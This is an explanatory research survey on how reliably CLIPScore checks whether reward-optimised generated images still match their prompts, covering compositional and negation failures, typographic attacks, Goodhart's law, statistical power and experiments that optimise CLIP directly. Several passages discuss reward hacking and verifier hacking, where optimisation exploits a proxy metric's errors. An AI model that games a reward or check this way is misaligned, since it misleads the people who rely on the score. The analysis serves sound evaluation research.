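*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. In its main tests, a model chooses between two captions for one image, so guessing gives 50%. One test swaps the objects in a relation, turning "the dog is behind the tree" into "the tree is behind the dog". Another swaps the attributes of two objects, turning "the black jacket and the blue sky" into "the blue jacket and the black sky".

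CLIP chose the right caption in 63% of the relation cases and 62% of the attribute cases. It averaged only 56% for positions such as "behind". This can't be due to tiny objects, because the researchers used only objects that filled a reasonable part of the picture and cropped the image around them.

Another problem with ARO is that some of its wrong captions, such as "the grass is eating the horse", are so absurd that people can reject them without seeing the image. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two programs that never received the image. One rated how plausible a sentence was, and the other checked its grammar. Between them, they beat all 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten existing test tasks, including tasks from ARO.

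Hsieh and colleagues then built SugarCrepe, a set of 7,512 examples with more natural wrong captions. ChatGPT wrote the captions, and people removed any that happened to fit the picture. The team then selected examples so that the plausibility and grammar programs each scored the right caption higher only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

SugarCrepe didn't remove every clue from its captions. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model on COCO, the photo collection from which SugarCrepe takes its images, then tested it on SugarCrepe without showing it any pictures. It averaged 82.4%, against 72.9% for CLIP with the pictures. The table shows accuracy by type of change.

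| Change in the wrong caption | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Best of 17 CLIP models | Captioning model without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 90.9 | 94.1 | 96.9 | 71.6 |
| One attribute replaced | 80.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 74.0 |
| One relation replaced | 69.2 | 65.2 | 74.8 | 81.6 |
| Two objects swapped | 61.4 | 60.2 | 67.5 | 74.4 |
| Two attributes swapped | 64.0 | 62.3 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
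| Absent object added | 77.2 | 78.3 | 93.1 | 97.8 |
| Absent attribute added | 68.8 | 71.5 | 86.1 | 99.3 |

Clues in the text are mostly a reason to doubt high scores, not low ones, so CLIP's low scores on swapped objects and attributes still show a weakness. People got at least 97% right on every type of change. SugarCrepe++, a later version, also makes shortcuts harder by requiring two differently worded correct captions to score higher than the wrong one.

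CLIPScore should usually detect that a cat has become a dog. It is less reliable when a second object is missing. In about 22% of cases, both OpenAI encoders in the table scored a caption that named something absent from the picture above the correct one. CLIPScore detects a single wrong colour more easily than two swapped colours, and it could easily miss a wrong arrangement, such as a cup beside a book instead of on top of it.

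Switching from ViT-B/32 to the larger ViT-L/14, now a common choice for scoring generated images, doesn't solve the problem. ViT-L/14 did better on replaced and added objects but slightly worse on relations and both kinds of swap.

### Why word order has so little effect

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that CLIP often behaves like a bag of words: it detects which things a text mentions but not how they relate. They attributed this to its contrastive training. In a large batch of web images, a photograph of a horse eating grass is compared mainly with captions about unrelated subjects. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to identify the right caption, because the batch is very unlikely to contain one about grass eating a horse. Training can therefore reduce the loss without using word order.

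To test this, the team shuffled the words of the captions in two photo collections and had several models match captions to images. Most models lost little accuracy. They also did well when the team left the captions intact and instead shuffled strips or squares cut from each image. So good results on ordinary matching tasks don't show that a model has captured the arrangement of a scene.

The obvious remedy was to add captions with swapped words to the training. The resulting model, NegCLIP, raised accuracy on ARO from 63% to 81% for relations and from 62% to 71% for attributes. Hsieh and colleagues found that NegCLIP raised accuracy from 71.6% to 94.4% on swaps produced by simple rules, as in ARO, but only from 63.3% to 75.3% on SugarCrepe's more natural swaps. Extra training on the same photographs without swapped captions reached 70.8% on SugarCrepe, so more than half of the gain there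 may have come from the extra training rather than the swapped captions.

### The information is there, but the comparison loses it

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) revised this account in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They asked whether CLIP's vectors lack information about which colour belongs to which object, or whether the comparison between image and text fails to use it.

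Researchers generated scenes containing two coloured shapes and trained linear classifiers to predict the colour of a given shape from a single image or text vector. On colour and shape combinations that were not in the training data, the classifiers were 96% accurate with the image vector and 100% with the text vector, compared with about 12% for guessing among the eight colours. Yet CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time. On two sets of rendered animals, the figures were 53% and 50%.

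A classifier might partly work out which colour goes with which shape from other clues. As a control, the team trained encoders to recognise the colours in a scene without linking them to shapes. Classifiers still reached 85% on the text vectors from these encoders but only 66% on the image vectors, so the result for images is more convincing. In another test, a classifier using CLIP's image vector detected a single red sphere among red cubes and green spheres more than 80% of the time, in scenes with up to 35 objects. Comparing the image with captions did no better than guessing.

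A little algebra shows how the comparison can lose the information. If v is the image vector and c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of the two captions, all scaled to length 1, then

cos(v, c₁) − cos(v, c₂) = v · (c₁ − c₂)

The difference c₁ − c₂ contains whatever distinguishes the two captions. If image vectors encode the same distinction in another direction, the product on the right can be close to zero, even though a classifier can read the colours from either the image vector or the caption vector. Koishigarina and colleagues found that the image and text classifiers relied on different directions, with a cosine similarity of only 0.20 between their weights for the coloured shapes.

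The team therefore left both encoders unchanged and multiplied every text vector c by a matrix A, which made the score for an image vector v equal to v · (A c). They trained A to score correct captions high and captions with swapped colours low. Accuracy on the coloured shapes rose from 58% to 95%, and the similarity between the classifiers' weights rose to 0.75.

The improvement was smaller on real photographs. With a matrix trained on COCO, ViT-B/32 rose from 63% to 82% on ARO's relations, from 63% to 69% on its attributes and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Some of this gain may come from overlap between the training photographs and the tests. A matrix trained on captions from the wider web reached 68% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Without swapped captions in the training data, accuracy on ARO's relations was only 59%.

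This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair CLIPScore. The matrix for ViT-B/32 has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 151 million in the full model. Researchers who have saved the image vectors from an old experiment could calculate the new score without processing the images again. The new scores would need their own baseline, though, because they aren't comparable with the old ones.

Using the repaired score alone would also be risky. The matrix made CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects, which is the skill needed to detect that a subject has disappeared. The tests on photographs mostly involved choosing the right caption, whereas the reward check compares images. It is sensible to report both scores and test the repaired one on optimised images.

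### Keeping the prompt and changing the image

Leiter and colleagues tested CLIPScore in a way closer to checking whether reward-optimised images match their prompts. Their benchmark includes comparisons that pair one prompt with two generated images, only one of which matches the prompt. Because the prompt is the same for both images, its wording can't reveal which one is correct.

The benchmark covers actions, shapes, sizes, positions, counting, negation, body parts and parts of things. For the hardest categories, the team used short prompts such as "a person left of a car" and generated 100 images for each. One person then spent about 25 hours removing images that didn't match. This cut the set from 56,000 images to about 23,800, including a few hundred replacements made with other models.

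On tests of choosing between images, CLIPScore, AlignScore, BLIP2-ITM and PickScore averaged at most 70% correct, while VQAScore averaged at least 85%. The gap was much smaller on tests of choosing between texts, where BLIP2-ITM reached 85%. A test that varies only the caption can therefore overstate how well a metric suits the reward check.

CLIP also counts poorly. In the CountBench test, a model must choose the number from two to ten that matches the objects in an image. *CountCLIP* (2024) reports 27.5% accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32, while guessing would give about 11%. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), which introduced the test, improved accuracy by training CLIP specifically on counting. Standard CLIP has some information about number, but not enough to check whether an image shows the right count. If the prompt specifies three dogs and the optimised image shows four, CLIPScore may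 hardly change.

CLIPScore handles negation even less reliably. If a prompt asks for a person and no car, the word "car" can raise the score of an image that contains a car. In tests by Leiter and colleagues, CLIPScore and the other vector-based metrics chose the right image less than 59% of the time. That figure includes easier prompts that ask for both objects, so accuracy on the negative prompts alone was probably lower.

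One reason is that people rarely describe what a picture doesn't show. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that such captions often don't match their images. An unwanted object can therefore appear in a reward-optimised image without lowering its CLIPScore. A generator that starts adding people to an "empty street" might even score higher.

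### Written words, long prompts and small details

CLIP also responds to writing inside an image. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This is called a typographic attack. A likely reason it works is that web captions in CLIP's training data often repeat the words printed on posters, book covers and packaging. A generator that writes "cat" on a wall could therefore get some of the score it would get for drawing a cat. Because this could hide a missing subject, it makes sense to look for stray lettering when CLIPScore stays high.

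CLIPScore also can't check details that appear only after CLIP's 77-token limit, such as a red scarf mentioned at the end of a long prompt. Some researchers shorten their prompts to fit. In *When Cultures Meet* (2025), Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues used a language model to condense detailed descriptions of people and landmarks into 77 tokens before generating the images.

The larger, automatically generated part of Leiter and colleagues' benchmark has prompts of up to 180 tokens. When one property of the image was changed, CLIPScore was higher for the matching image 73% of the time, compared with 85% for AlignScore and 86% for VQAScore. CLIP's limit on text length can't explain the whole gap, because PickScore is also built on CLIP and reached 82%.

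On Winoground, CLIP's image score was 13.0 for captions with one main verb or description and 3.7 for captions with two. CLIPScore is therefore a poor check for prompts that describe several things at once, even if they are well under CLIP's 77-token limit.

Small visual details can disappear before CLIP processes the image. Shrinking a square image from 1,024 to 224 pixels across reduces a dog's name tag from 20 pixels wide to about 4. ViT-B/32 then divides the image into patches that each cover an area 146 pixels across in the original, so the tag is only a small part of its patch. CLIPScore may then miss a wrong colour on a small object, a missing accessory or an extra finger.

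Body parts were among the hardest categories in Leiter and colleagues' tests, which used prompt pairs such as "a red ring finger" and "a red thumb". Every open-source metric they tried failed in at least 24% of these cases. Detail lost to low resolution could explain the failures, but a metric could also fail because it can't tell one finger from another or connect the finger with the right colour.

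CLIPScore can also react to changes that people can't see. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) altered pixel values by 1 in images from Stable Diffusion 3. CLIPScore changed by 0.74 points on average and 7.30 at most, while VQAScore changed by 0.44 on average. The study also found that CLIPScore's ranking of generators could change with the random seed, even with 1,000 prompts. A small drop for one image is therefore weak evidence that it matches its prompt less well, and a small change in the average is more trustworthy if it appears across several seeds.

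### What newer encoders still miss

More training data helps CLIP models most with identifying objects. The best CLIP models in SugarCrepe, trained on billions of image-text pairs, detected 97% of replaced objects, close to the human result of 100%. For swapped objects, the best model reached only 67.5%, against 99% for people. Larger CLIP encoders should make CLIPScore better at detecting a missing subject, but there is much less reason to expect them to make it reliable at detecting a wrong arrangement.

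Some newer versions accept longer texts. *HANCLIP* (2026) tested models with a limit of 248 tokens, enough for many detailed prompts. But it also reports that many modern models score close to chance on negation in NegBench, a benchmark introduced by *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025). NegBench tests whether models can find images that contain one thing but not another, and choose between descriptions that differ only in what they affirm or deny. HANCLIP's additional training improved results across several encoders. For one of them, accuracy rose by 12.8 percentage points on questions that combine something present with something absent, and by less on purely negative ones.

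The problem with colours persists. *WeGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, gives an example in which two subjects have swapped colours but CLIPScore remains high because everything named in the prompt is still visible.

Models that process the image and the prompt together do better on these errors. Leiter and colleagues tested each metric in 16 settings, changing either the text or the image in each of eight categories. CLIPScore got more than one in five comparisons wrong in 81% of the settings, and VQAScore did so in 35%. VQAScore with GPT-4o never exceeded that error rate, but running it on this benchmark cost about $150. The comparison didn't include SigLIP 2, a 2025 Google encoder that, like CLIP, compares separate image and text vectors, so it doesn't show how much switching to that model would help.

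## What theory predicts for a similarity score used as a check

When a researcher compares CLIPScores from before and after optimisation, errors that are the same in both cancel out. The comparison becomes unreliable when optimisation changes the size or direction of the errors. Some simple mathematics shows when to expect this.

### Errors that the reward and CLIPScore share

Write the CLIPScore of an image as

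s = a + f

where a is the image's true adherence to its prompt, on the same scale as the score, and f is the error. Careful human ratings are the closest anyone can get to a. The error f covers everything else that affects the score, such as the image's style or CLIP's tendency to treat a prompt as a bag of words.

CLIP can choose the right caption for a picture and still rank pictures wrongly against a single caption. *Towards Alleviating Text-to-Image Retrieval Hallucination for CLIP in Zero-shot Learning* (2024) describes a test with 100 pictures of dogs and 100 of people. CLIP was 99.5% accurate at deciding whether "dog" or "person" fitted a picture better, but many of the dog pictures scored higher on the caption "person" than pictures of people did. If optimisation turned a person into a dog, CLIPScore could therefore stay the same or rise.

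Now suppose someone generates many images from an unchanged model and keeps those with a high reward r. Assume that a, f and r follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so that each has a bell curve and straight lines describe how they vary together. The average score of images with a given reward is then

E[s | r] = E[s] + (Cov(s, r) / Var(r)) × (r − E[r])

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward, and the covariance Cov(s, r) is positive if s and r tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Since s is the sum of a and f, its covariance with r is the sum of theirs. If selection raises the average reward by Δr, the expected change in CLIPScore is

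Δs = ((Cov(a, r) + Cov(f, r)) / Var(r)) × Δr

The table shows the result for Var(r) = 1, Cov(a, r) = −0.2 and a reward gain of 2, which is about the gain expected from keeping the best of 30 images. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Cov(f, r) | Change in adherence | Change in error | Change in CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
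| +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

Adherence falls by the same amount in every row, but CLIPScore can fall more than adherence does, stay level or rise. How well it works as a check depends on how its error varies with the reward, not on the size of the error. A noisy score can be a good check if its errors are unrelated to the reward. Even a score that agrees well with human ratings can be a bad check if it still overrates high-reward images.

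For a reward such as brightness, Cov(f, r) should be close to zero, because a program computes brightness from the pixels without using CLIP. It may not be exactly zero, since CLIP could respond to brightness itself. Researchers can test this by slightly brightening ordinary images and scoring them again. The content hasn't changed, so any change in the score is error.

The Aesthetic Score is a harder case, because it uses the same image vector as CLIPScore when both rely on ViT-L/14. Suppose the encoder's vector differs by e from an error-free encoder's. The Aesthetic Score then shifts by w · e, where w holds its weights, and the cosine shifts by roughly c · e, where c is the prompt's vector. Across many images, the covariance of these two shifts is wᵀΣc, where Σ is the covariance matrix of e, and it would be zero only by coincidence. Its sign can change with the prompt, so a shared encoder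 could hide a drop in image-text match for one prompt and exaggerate it for another.

Preference scorers such as PickScore are less closely related to CLIPScore, since further training has changed their weights. Work on language models suggests that shared pretraining still matters. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models pretrained separately resisted reward hacking better than groups that differed only in their final training, but optimisation could still exploit mistakes that all the members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces hacking when their errors are independent and average out to zero, but models tuned from the same base may not meet that condition.

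The most direct test comes from machine translation. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 translations of each text and kept the one that scored highest on a chosen metric. Choosing with MetricX, a neural metric, raised the score on another neural metric, XCOMET-XXL, from 82.3 for the model's ordinary translations to 85.5, but lowered BLEU, which counts matching words, from 26.4 to 18.1. Human raters judged translations chosen by a single metric to be no better overall than the ordinary ones.

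So a held-out metric improved even though people saw no improvement, as expected under the shared-error model. The drop in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because BLEU also penalises correct rewording. But the disagreement was a useful warning, and it appeared only because Kovacs and colleagues also used very different metrics.

### Goodhart's law and a metric that nobody optimises

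Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A researcher who only records CLIPScore doesn't make it a target, but selecting for the reward also selects for anything that varies with the reward, including errors in CLIPScore.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, choosing images with a high proxy score also chooses images with lucky errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for a proxy that equals the goal plus independent Gaussian noise. Each extra unit of the proxy brings an expected gain in the goal of

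Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

This fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions the goal keeps improving, but more slowly than the proxy. In the paper's experiments with language models, the true reward rose and then fell, so regressional effects alone couldn't explain the fall.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. For a proxy M that is the sum of a goal G and an error ξ, they showed that the expected goal under strong selection grows in proportion to the proxy, with slope

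(Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2 Cov(G, ξ))

The slope from regressing G on M is Cov(G, M) / Var(M), the same kind of slope as in the formula for Δs. It must be positive under the theory's assumption that the goal varies more than the error. This guarantee doesn't apply to brightness, which was never meant to approximate prompt adherence.

The results also depend on the errors being Gaussian. In another example, where very large errors are more common and occur mostly when the goal is low, the expected goal shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter. In one version, once the threshold for the proxy is high enough, doubling it cuts the expected goal to a quarter. A slope measured on ordinary images would not show this decline.

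Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship breaks down outside the range where people observed it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Best-of-N mostly avoids this problem, but fine-tuning and noise optimisation can reach images far outside that range, such as nearly black frames, where either covariance may change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the eventual fall in true reward in its experiments mainly to this kind of failure.

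In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the relationship between a proxy and the goal. For example, if a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, their scores on two related tests may both rise without much learning, and each score then predicts the other less well. Similarly, making images look more like typical captioned web photographs could raise both a CLIP-based reward and CLIPScore without adding anything the prompt asked for.

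Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, so it applies less naturally here. Researchers can still turn CLIPScore into a target by using it to choose which version of a model to publish. Suppose 20 versions match their prompts equally well, and their average CLIPScores differ only by random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest-scoring version would then be about 0.56 points above the average of the 20 by luck alone. Scoring the chosen version on new prompts removes the part of this advantage that came from the choice of prompts, but not an error that affects the version's images on every prompt.

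### Extra detail in the image

Optimisation often adds things that the prompt neither requested nor ruled out, such as a richer background or finer texture. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP penalises such additions. They split the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t, written I(v;t), and the part that the text doesn't cover, written I(v|t). Their approximation for the cosine is

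CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) × (I(v;t) + I(v|t)) )

where I(t) is the information in the text. Suppose that I(t) = I(v;t) = 4, so the image contains everything in the prompt, and that I(v|t) = 5. The score is 4 / √(4 × 9), or 0.67. If a more elaborate background raises I(v|t) to 12, the score falls to 4 / √(4 × 16), or 0.50, although adherence hasn't changed.

These numbers are illustrative, and real cosines are much lower. For an image that contains the whole prompt to score a more typical 0.30, I(v|t) would have to be about 40. Adding the same 7 units would then lower the score only to about 0.28. When the cosine is multiplied by 100, that is still a two-point drop, large enough for someone to mistake it for a loss of adherence.

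The formula also implies that the score can rise when an image matches its prompt less well, which is the more worrying error for a check. Suppose optimisation simplifies the image, so that I(v|t) falls from 12 to 5, and also removes a quarter of what the prompt asked for, so that I(v;t) falls from 4 to 3. The score then rises from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward for small files could have this effect, because it favours plain images.

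To support their argument, Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts and had language models add detail to them without changing the subject. Six generators made images from both versions of each prompt. The table shows the scores for both versions. The BLIP matching score comes from a network that processes the image and text together.

| Generator | CLIP cosine | BLIP matching score | Aesthetic Score |
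|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.697 → 0.575 | 5.88 → 6.17 |
| SDXL | 0.367 → 0.338 | 0.807 → 0.715 | 6.45 → 6.86 |
| SD 3.5 Turbo | 0.340 → 0.326 | 0.831 → 0.757 | 6.56 → 6.78 |
| SD 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.356 → 0.334 | 0.881 → 0.800 | 6.40 → 6.70 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.349 → 0.335 | 0.866 → 0.800 | 6.44 → 6.69 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333 → 0.326 | 0.818 → 0.791 | 6.64 → 6.85 |

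CLIP's cosine similarity fell for every generator while the Aesthetic Score rose. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the formula would give this drop if the total information in the images grew by 18% and prompt adherence stayed the same.

### How far to trust the formula

The table doesn't show that adherence stayed the same. BLIP's matching score fell too, and the formula doesn't explain that drop because the score isn't a cosine. Its drops were also largest for roughly the same generators as CLIP's. Perhaps both models penalise extra detail, but some images may have lost part of the original prompt. Experts checked 1,000 examples from a related dataset and judged that 95% of the images met the requirements, but those images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. An older generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 may follow long prompts less well.

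Other results in the same paper fit the formula poorly. In pairs of a detailed image and the image people had preferred in an earlier collection, CLIP scored the detailed one higher 52.8% of the time. A strong penalty for detail should have put this figure well below 50%, unless the detailed images also matched their prompts better. The team also fine-tuned SD 3.5 Turbo with a reward for visual quality. The size of the compressed images, a rough measure of detail, rose from 313 to 335 on one set of prompts, and CLIP's cosine rose slightly on another, from 0.340 to 0.342.

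The theory also has gaps. Ba and colleagues state the formula without deriving it. They also argue that CLIP's training makes the encoder keep only the image information that helps match captions. If so, much of the extra detail should never reach the image vector, so that detail couldn't lower the cosine.

Experiments by Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, suggest that the kind of detail matters. They trained small CLIP-like models on altered pictures of handwritten digits and varied which property, such as colour or thickness, the captions always mentioned. In each case, that property had the strongest influence on the vectors. Ordinary captions usually name the main objects, so an extra person should affect CLIPScore more than finer fur on a dog, even if the fur adds more information to the image.

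*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) gives a better-founded account of what the score measures. Under CLIP's training loss, the ideal similarity is the pointwise mutual information of image and text plus a constant:

ln( p(t | v) / p(t) ) + constant

Here p(t | v) is the probability of the caption given the image, and p(t) is its overall probability. CLIP multiplies the cosine by a learned factor, about 100 in the released models, before computing its loss, so the formula describes CLIPScore on the scale often used for image generation. The caption "a dog" is less likely for an image of a dog in a busy market, because people would tend to mention the market. If the caption's probability halves, the ideal score falls by ln 2, or about 0.7 points. Finer fur that wouldn't change the caption doesn't lower the ideal score.

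Under this account, detail can also lower the score, but only if it is detail that people would write about. One limit, which *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) points out, is that a cosine is bounded and can't take every value that pointwise mutual information can. A reward that adds objects or scenery will probably cause some false alarms, but neither formula is accurate enough to correct for them. A drop in the score is therefore a reason to look at the images or ask a vision-language model whether the requested objects are still there.

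### How many prompts it takes to detect a drop

Even if CLIPScore's errors had nothing to do with the reward, random variation could hide a real drop. If a researcher scores the same n prompts before and after optimisation, the smallest average drop that a standard test would detect is roughly

2.8 × σ_d / √n

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the change from prompt to prompt. The factor 2.8 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ both times, and the correlation between scores before and after is ρ, then σ_d = σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

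Published values for σ are hard to find. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) reports a mean cosine of 0.278 between generated images and summaries of their prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.344. The standard deviation must be a misprint, because values between 0 and 0.4 with that mean can't have one above about 0.18. The intended figure was probably 0.0344, or 3.44 points after multiplying the cosine by 100. The table uses this value, with invented correlations.

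| Number of prompts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With 10 prompts, a drop of two points could easily go undetected, and the formula slightly overstates how well such small samples reveal a drop. A steady score on a handful of prompts is therefore weak evidence. Using the same prompts before and after optimisation makes a drop much easier to detect if the two sets of scores are strongly correlated.

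Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *FlashEval*, measured how small samples affect rankings by average CLIPScore. They ranked image generators on random sets of prompts and compared each ranking with the one from the full collection. Kendall's tau was about 0.35 with 10 prompts and 0.69 with 100, so, ignoring ties, about 67% and 85% of generator pairs were in the same order as in the full ranking. Some generators differed only in settings such as numerical precision, so the differences could be as subtle as those from mild optimisation.

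Human ratings also depend on which prompts are used. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) repeatedly drew random sets of prompts and found that it took more than 100 to compare four generators consistently. Fine-tuning adds more randomness, because runs with different random seeds produce different models.

*What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) handles variation from both prompts and training seeds well. It compares image models on the same prompts, resamples those prompts 2,000 times to see how much the average difference depends on which ones are used, and reports separate intervals across up to eight training seeds.

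### Failures that an average hides

Suppose optimisation removes the subject from the image on 5 of 100 prompts, and CLIPScore falls by 6 points on each. If the other 95 scores rise by 0.4, the average goes up by 0.08. If the other 95 don't change, the average falls by only 0.3, too little to detect with 100 prompts in any column of the table above. A list of the largest drops would show all five failures.

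*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports that fine-tuning SD 3.5 Turbo with HPS as the reward raised the mean CLIP cosine from 0.337 to 0.350, even though the tuned model had the higher CLIP score on only 37% of samples. If both figures describe the same images, the cosine for those 37% must have risen by at least 0.035 on average to produce the increase in the mean.

The comparison is open to some doubt, because every tuned model in the paper has a mean at least 1.3 points above the original's, even though many scored higher than the original on fewer than half the samples. Part of this might be because the team scored the original model differently. Either way, judging by the mean alone, the improvement would have seemed broad.

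The paper also shows that the scores images can reach differ between prompts. The researchers generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and scored them with ICT, a reward built by fine-tuning CLIP. The range and the highest score varied considerably from prompt to prompt. CLIPScore probably varies in the same way, since the wording of a prompt affects the score.

A single cut-off for all prompts is therefore a poor way to detect failures. For example, images from the unchanged model might score between 20 and 24 on one prompt and between 28 and 34 on another. A cut-off of 25 would reject every one of those images for the first prompt. It would also accept an optimised image that scores 26 on the second, even though the unchanged model's images for that prompt all score higher. A better check is to generate a few dozen images per prompt from the unchanged model and see where the optimised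 image's score falls within their range.

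## Experiments that optimise CLIPScore itself

The most direct way to learn how far CLIPScore can rise without a better match to the prompt is to optimise it, then evaluate the resulting images with human raters or an unrelated metric. Researchers have used methods ranging from weak optimisation, which picks the highest-scoring image from a batch, to strong optimisation, which edits the pixels directly. An early OpenAI experiment with moderately strong optimisation already found that human judgements disagreed with CLIP scores.

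### CLIP guidance in GLIDE

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, trained a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters and compared two ways of steering it towards a prompt at every denoising step.

CLIP guidance nudges the half-finished image in the direction that raises its similarity to the prompt. If the model's prediction for the next, slightly cleaner image has mean μ and variance Σ, the guided mean is

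μ_guided = μ + s × Σ × (gradient of f(x) · g(c) with respect to x)

where x is the current noisy image, f(x) and g(c) are the image and text embeddings, and s sets the strength. Ordinary CLIP models never trained on images full of noise, so the team trained a special version that had.

Classifier-free guidance needs no second model. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty text, and the program exaggerates the difference:

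ε_guided = ε(x, no text) + s × [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x, no text)]

With s = 1 this is the ordinary prediction, and with s = 3 the prompt has three times its usual effect. The team fine-tuned the model with 20% of the captions blanked out to prepare it for empty texts.

On captions from the COCO photo collection, CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance could at the same FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. But classifier-free guidance was as good or better on nearly every other trade-off the team plotted. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, images that raise CLIP's score without matching the caption any better. They therefore had people compare pairs of images, 1,000 times for match to the caption and 1,000 times for realism, with each method set to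 the strength that people liked best. The table shows the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a wider gap means that the higher-rated side wins more often.

| Guidance | Match to caption | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

By the Elo formula, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 62% of the time on prompt match and 71% on realism. CLIP guidance would still beat the unguided model about 69% of the time on prompt match. Its higher CLIP score therefore reflected a real improvement, but overstated it enough to wrongly rank CLIP guidance above classifier-free guidance.

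The human ratings are consistent with the adversarial explanation but don't prove it, because nobody identified the features responsible. The automatic scores also came from images 64 pixels across, while people compared images 256 pixels across. The team computed the CLIP score with OpenAI's ViT-B/16, not the model that guided the images. The guiding model had a larger encoder and was trained on noisy images, although half of its training data came from the collection used for CLIP. Optimising one CLIP model evidently inflated the score from another, which makes the result more worrying for anyone who uses CLIPScore as a check.

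### Choosing among finished images

Selecting images by CLIP score optimises the score less strongly than guidance does, because CLIP has no influence on how the candidates are generated. Nichol and colleagues also compared their model with DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier generator, with and without using CLIP to pick DALL-E's best image from a large batch. Without selection, DALL-E won 17% of comparisons on match to the caption at one sampling setting and 20% at another, counting ties as half. With selection, it won 29% and 31%. Its share of wins on realism changed little, from 9% to 11% at the first setting and from 16% to 13% at the second. Selection by CLIP therefore improved how well people thought the images matched their captions, with little or no loss of realism.

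Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested selection on FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator. For each of 200 prompts, they made about 96 candidates and kept the one that a chosen score ranked highest. They evaluated the selected images with the other scores and with a model judge, the multimodal language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The judge rated five qualities from 0 to 100, including accuracy to the prompt, and the table gives the average.

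| Score used to select | CLIPScore | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single image) | 0.71 | 5.79 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| CLIPScore | 0.82 | 5.68 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.69 | 6.38 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| ImageReward | 0.74 | 5.81 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three combined | 0.77 | 6.06 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting by CLIPScore improved ImageReward and the judge's rating, so at least part of the gain was real. But the images with the highest CLIPScore were not the best ones. The judge gave a better rating to images selected by ImageReward, even though their CLIPScore rose much less, from 0.71 to 0.74. Ma and colleagues call this effect verifier hacking, meaning that the search settles on whatever the selecting score rewards. The damage was mild, since selecting by CLIPScore lowered the Aesthetic Score by only about 2%.

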